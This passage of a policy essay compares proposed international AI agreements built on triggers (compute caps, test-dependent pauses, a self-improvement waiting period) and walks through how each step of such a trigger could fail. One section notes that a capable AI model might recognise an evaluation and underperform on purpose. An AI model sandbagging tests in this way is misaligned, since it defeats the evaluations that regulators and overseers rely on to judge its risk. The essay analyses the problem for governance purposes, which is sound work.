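A political council would set the boundaries between the levels, and a scientific commission would assess which level a system belonged to. If experts disagreed about the risk, regulators would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. The rules would therefore tighten as AI became more dangerous, without a new treaty. States would still have to accept the safety protocol, and critics expect them to refuse.

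A duty to negotiate does not oblige anyone to agree. Members of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that they must also conclude those talks, but they have not agreed on a disarmament treaty. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that states might ratify an AI convention and then reject its protocols. They also warn that a weak convention could create the illusion of comprehensive regulation and displace better solutions, which is close to the critics' argument about displacement.

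Negotiators could strengthen a deadline by deciding what happens if they miss it. For example, a modest compute cap in an annex could take effect automatically after three years unless the members had replaced it. A state that disliked the cap would then have a reason to negotiate, whereas under an ordinary deadline it gains by stalling.

### A limit that depends on test results

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a conditional treaty that would put the limit in the first agreement but apply it only to models that fail a test. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it as algorithms improved. Developers would have to let an institute test any model above the threshold at agreed intervals during training. The institute could examine the model's inner workings as well as its answers. If it found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make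 the developer pause.

The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models and would need the United States and China as members. Unlike Cass-Beggs and colleagues, its drafters would not exempt an international laboratory. They also want governments to require incident reports straight away, because people may support limits only after seeing concrete harm.

A company whose models always passed would only have to follow procedures, which might make the treaty easier to accept. But the proposal does not specify how long a pause would last or what would happen if a government rejected the finding. The second omission is serious because an institute may be able to test thoroughly only the models developed in its own country. The treaty would therefore depend on the American and Chinese governments trusting results from each other's institutes.

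### A pause to negotiate

Under another plan, the United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month at the start of an intelligence explosion, when AI begins to speed up technological progress as dramatically as the industrial revolution did. A panel of experts would decide when that point had arrived, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data.

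During that month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and other matters the explosion had made urgent. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal American models. The United States would probably still have the final say.

This plan can start without a treaty, since one country makes the promise and the others earn a seat by matching it. By the time the month came, politicians would have clearer evidence than they have now, and negotiators could use much better AI to help them. If the United States were more than a month ahead, it would keep its lead.

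A month is very little time for diplomacy, though. In 1945, delegates from 50 countries took two months to finish the United Nations Charter in San Francisco, working from a draft that the great powers had prepared the year before. The Charter came into force four months later. Delegates to an AI convention would therefore need to arrive with nearly complete drafts, and they would have to extend the pause or accept a gap before the new rules applied. The plan also suits only some takeoff speeds. The convention would meet too late if takeoff lasted days or weeks, and ordinary diplomacy might be enough if it lasted many years.

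### Limits first, with terms for lifting them

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) takes the ozone convention as a model but reverses its order. The convention's members agreed to study the problem before they restricted anything. Finke thinks AI is moving too fast for that, so states should cap training compute immediately and work out later when to relax the cap.

The cap would last five years. A new organisation would spend that time proposing conditions for raising it. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. But they would also have to agree to an extension, so a state that wanted to end the cap might only have to refuse, much as some countries refused a second round of Kyoto caps.

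Good conditions for lifting the cap are hard to choose. Finke considers a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause accidents on purpose, and a lack of accidents with today's models would be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe. A panel of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments would be giving up more control. A fixed date is easy to verify, but the cap would end then whether or not lifting it was safe, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race ahead.

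Finke looked at a range of arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 did contain a condition for relaxing one of its limits. It limited new battleships' guns to 14 inches but allowed 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the higher limit applied. That trigger worked smoothly because it gave navies more freedom, whereas a trigger that restricts AI would have to take effect against the wishes of some of the states it binds.

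Finke's design meets the critics' objection about timing better than the others because the limit applies from the beginning. It also needs the most political will. Finke assumes that governments already fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

### A waiting period between models

Amodei's latest plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls for a US federal law on frontier AI rather than a treaty. The law should have five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

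The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. It is a substantive limit with a simple trigger. The wait begins whenever a company finishes training such a model, and nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous.

Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months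 apart.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short and thinks AI companies need to stop rather than slow down slightly. Häggström supposes that full self-improvement might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

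Even a short wait would set a minimum length for each round of self-improvement, and Ord identified that length as one of the main factors in how steep an intelligence explosion can be. But someone has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, and Anthropic currently decides that for itself.

Amodei also wants the federal law to be a floor that states could build on in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, though he considers the level of safety Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate".

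### One trigger from start to finish

Writing out one trigger in full makes these designs easier to compare. The example below is invented, but most of its parts come from the proposals. It assumes an agreement between the United States and China that begins with reporting and testing.

1. Evaluators measure how much AI is speeding up each leading company's progress towards more capable models. The threshold is a threefold speed-up.
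2. Each country's AI safety institute tests its own companies every three months and sends the evidence to a joint commission.
3. The commission has nine scientists, three from each country and three from elsewhere. They have two weeks to decide whether a company has crossed the threshold, and six votes are enough.
4. The finding takes effect two weeks later unless both governments reject it.
5. Companies in both countries must then stop all training runs above an agreed size and stop using their newest models for AI research. They may go on selling existing products.
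6. The pause lasts 90 days, and the commission can extend it once, to 180 days. During that time the governments negotiate a lasting limit from a draft they have already prepared.
7. A government that objects can appeal to an arbitrator but must obey the pause until the arbitrator rules. If it refuses, the other government may let its own companies resume.

The speed-up is a natural measure because recursive self-improvement could make takeoff short. It is also close to the current figures. According to The Straits Times, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Constantin notes that Anthropic had already said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

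The voting rules are meant to prevent a veto. Neither the three American scientists nor the three Chinese scientists could block a finding against a company from their own country if the other six agreed. No single government could reject the finding afterwards.

### How each step can fail

A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could make its AI look less useful than it was. *International Agreements on AI Safety* points out that small changes in how testers word their instructions can greatly change a model's score, and the developer usually knows best how to get good results from its model. Volkswagen cheated on tests in a similar way when it fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. A capable AI model might also recognise a test and underperform without anyone at the company intending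 it. Evaluators who work inside a company would be harder to fool, because they could watch the AI do ordinary research instead of a special exercise.

Tests can also come too late. Suppose the speed-up doubles every six months, which is an assumption for illustration and not a forecast. A company could cross the threshold the day after a test, so the pause might begin as much as four months later, after the three months until the next test and the month for a decision. By then:

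Speed-up when the pause begins = threshold × 2^(delay in months ÷ 6)

| How often evaluators test | Longest delay | Speed-up by then, if the threshold is 3 | Threshold needed to pause by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every three months** | 4 months | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| **Every month** | 2 months | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| **Continuously** | 1 month | 3.4 | 2.7 |

With tests every three months, governments would have to set the threshold at 1.9 to be sure of pausing before the speed-up reached 3. METR has already found about that level at Anthropic, so the pause might start as soon as the agreement came into force. A trigger with a wide enough safety margin can become an immediate limit, which the reluctant states were trying to avoid. More frequent testing allows a higher threshold, which gives even governments that dislike limits a reason to accept inspectors.

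The table assumes smooth growth, but a single new model could jump well past the threshold. A trigger based only on scheduled tests would miss the jump until the next test, so the agreement should also require a test before a company uses a new frontier model in its own research. Amodei's waiting period would allow time for that test.

Governments could dispute the finding even if the tests were honest. A high score is often ambiguous, because a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. An early threshold also risks a false alarm. If companies paused and nothing dangerous followed, governments might ignore the next warning.

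The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows that governments can refuse to accept the result of an automatic rule. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore help restore the sanctions but could not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A government that rejected a finding under an AI agreement could likewise let its companies carry on, regardless of the voting rules.

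The pause would make secret development more tempting, because a company that kept working could overtake its rivals. Finke reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a state could build one during a 180-day pause, though satellites would probably spot it. Inspectors would find it much harder to notice researchers using existing chips to test better algorithms, and the gains from that work would remain after the pause.

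A government could also withdraw. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months' notice, so that states can respond if an outsider starts to catch up. That would be too short in the example, because a government that gave notice on the first day of a 180-day pause would be free again two months before the pause ended. The notice period therefore has to be longer than the longest possible pause, but a longer notice period makes governments more reluctant to join.

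Even if every step worked, the pause could end without a lasting limit, leaving the governments where they started but with less time. They could reduce this risk by agreeing that the draft limit applies provisionally until they replace it, though they would again have to accept more when they sign.

### Whether unwilling states would sign

Critics can answer that a government unwilling to accept a limit now will also object to a trigger that would impose one automatically later. Knowing what the trigger would do, the government will either refuse it or insist on a threshold so high that the pause never begins. The AI summits give some support for this, because governments dropped the risk thresholds planned at Seoul even though crossing one would not have obliged anyone to stop.

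The reply is that a limit that may never apply costs less to sign:

Expected cost of signing = chance that the trigger applies × cost of the pause

Suppose a pause would cost a country $100 billion, and its government thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will ever reach the threshold. Signing then has an expected cost of $10 billion, compared with $100 billion for an immediate pause. A government that considers the danger much more likely would value the same agreement highly. The two can make a deal because they disagree about the future, much as two people can make a bet.

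Cass-Beggs and colleagues similarly expect states to be more willing to promise to share the wealth from AI, and to keep that promise, if they make it before anyone knows how large the gains will be. They would also rather design restrictions in advance than leave governments to improvise during a crisis. Their safety protocol would strictly limit few systems if AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, so sceptics would lose little if they were right.

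But the bargain becomes less attractive to the sceptical government once the trigger applies, because the pause is then certain to cost $100 billion and the company that crossed the threshold may be one of its own. European governments have been in this position. In 1997 they agreed, largely at Germany's insistence, that countries sharing the euro could face fines if their budget deficits stayed above 3% of national income. By November 2003 both France and Germany had broken the limit, and the finance ministers put the procedure against them on hold.

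A trigger therefore makes an agreement easier to sign but not easier to obey. Penalties could improve compliance, and so could the evidence that sets off the trigger. A government that had dismissed self-improving AI as science fiction might change its mind when its own institute reported a threefold speed-up. Evidence of a large deficit would not have had that effect under the euro rules, because the French and German governments did not think a deficit could end in catastrophe.

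Critics who fear that people will lose control of AI also object that a trigger protects people only if its threshold comes before the danger. MIRI's drafters argue that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so they would accept an early threshold only if it were low enough to apply almost immediately. Someone who expects warning signs before a disaster has much more reason to favor triggers.

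The critics' answer is convincing about governments that object to any restriction, possibly including the current US government. It is less convincing about governments that mainly doubt the forecasts, because a trigger requires them to give up very little unless the forecasts come true.

### How to tell whether an agreement is built to escalate

These designs suggest six features to look for in an AI agreement. The table applies them to the US-China incident channel and the UN's Global Dialogue.

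| Feature | US-China channel | UN Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| **A date for deciding on limits** | None published | None; the review due from September 2027 concerns its mandate |
| **A measurable threshold** | None published | None |
| **Independent experts who can say that a company has crossed it** | None | A scientific panel, but without access to companies |
| **A restriction that follows, with a stated length** | None | None |
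| **A rule that one state's objection cannot block the restriction** | None; both governments must agree to anything new | None; General Assembly resolutions cannot impose a limit on states |
| **A notice period longer than the restriction** | None; either side can stop taking part | None; states do not have to attend |

Neither arrangement can escalate without a new political decision. An agreement can be useful without all six features, but if it has no date or threshold, its members have no agreed time to consider a limit.

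It would be fairly easy to add a threshold to the channel if the governments agreed on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, as the Chinese side wanted. They could also promise to meet within ten days of such an event to consider a joint pause. That promise would still be procedural, and either side could refuse the pause, but they would be discussing a limit when both were most likely to want one.

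The Dialogue is further from agreeing on limits, because its members have discussed access to AI much more than limits on it. The General Assembly could still ask the scientific panel to report each year on whether published evidence shows that AI has reached specified capabilities. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but such a finding would be a statement of fact, and governments could make it the trigger for limits in a separate agreement.
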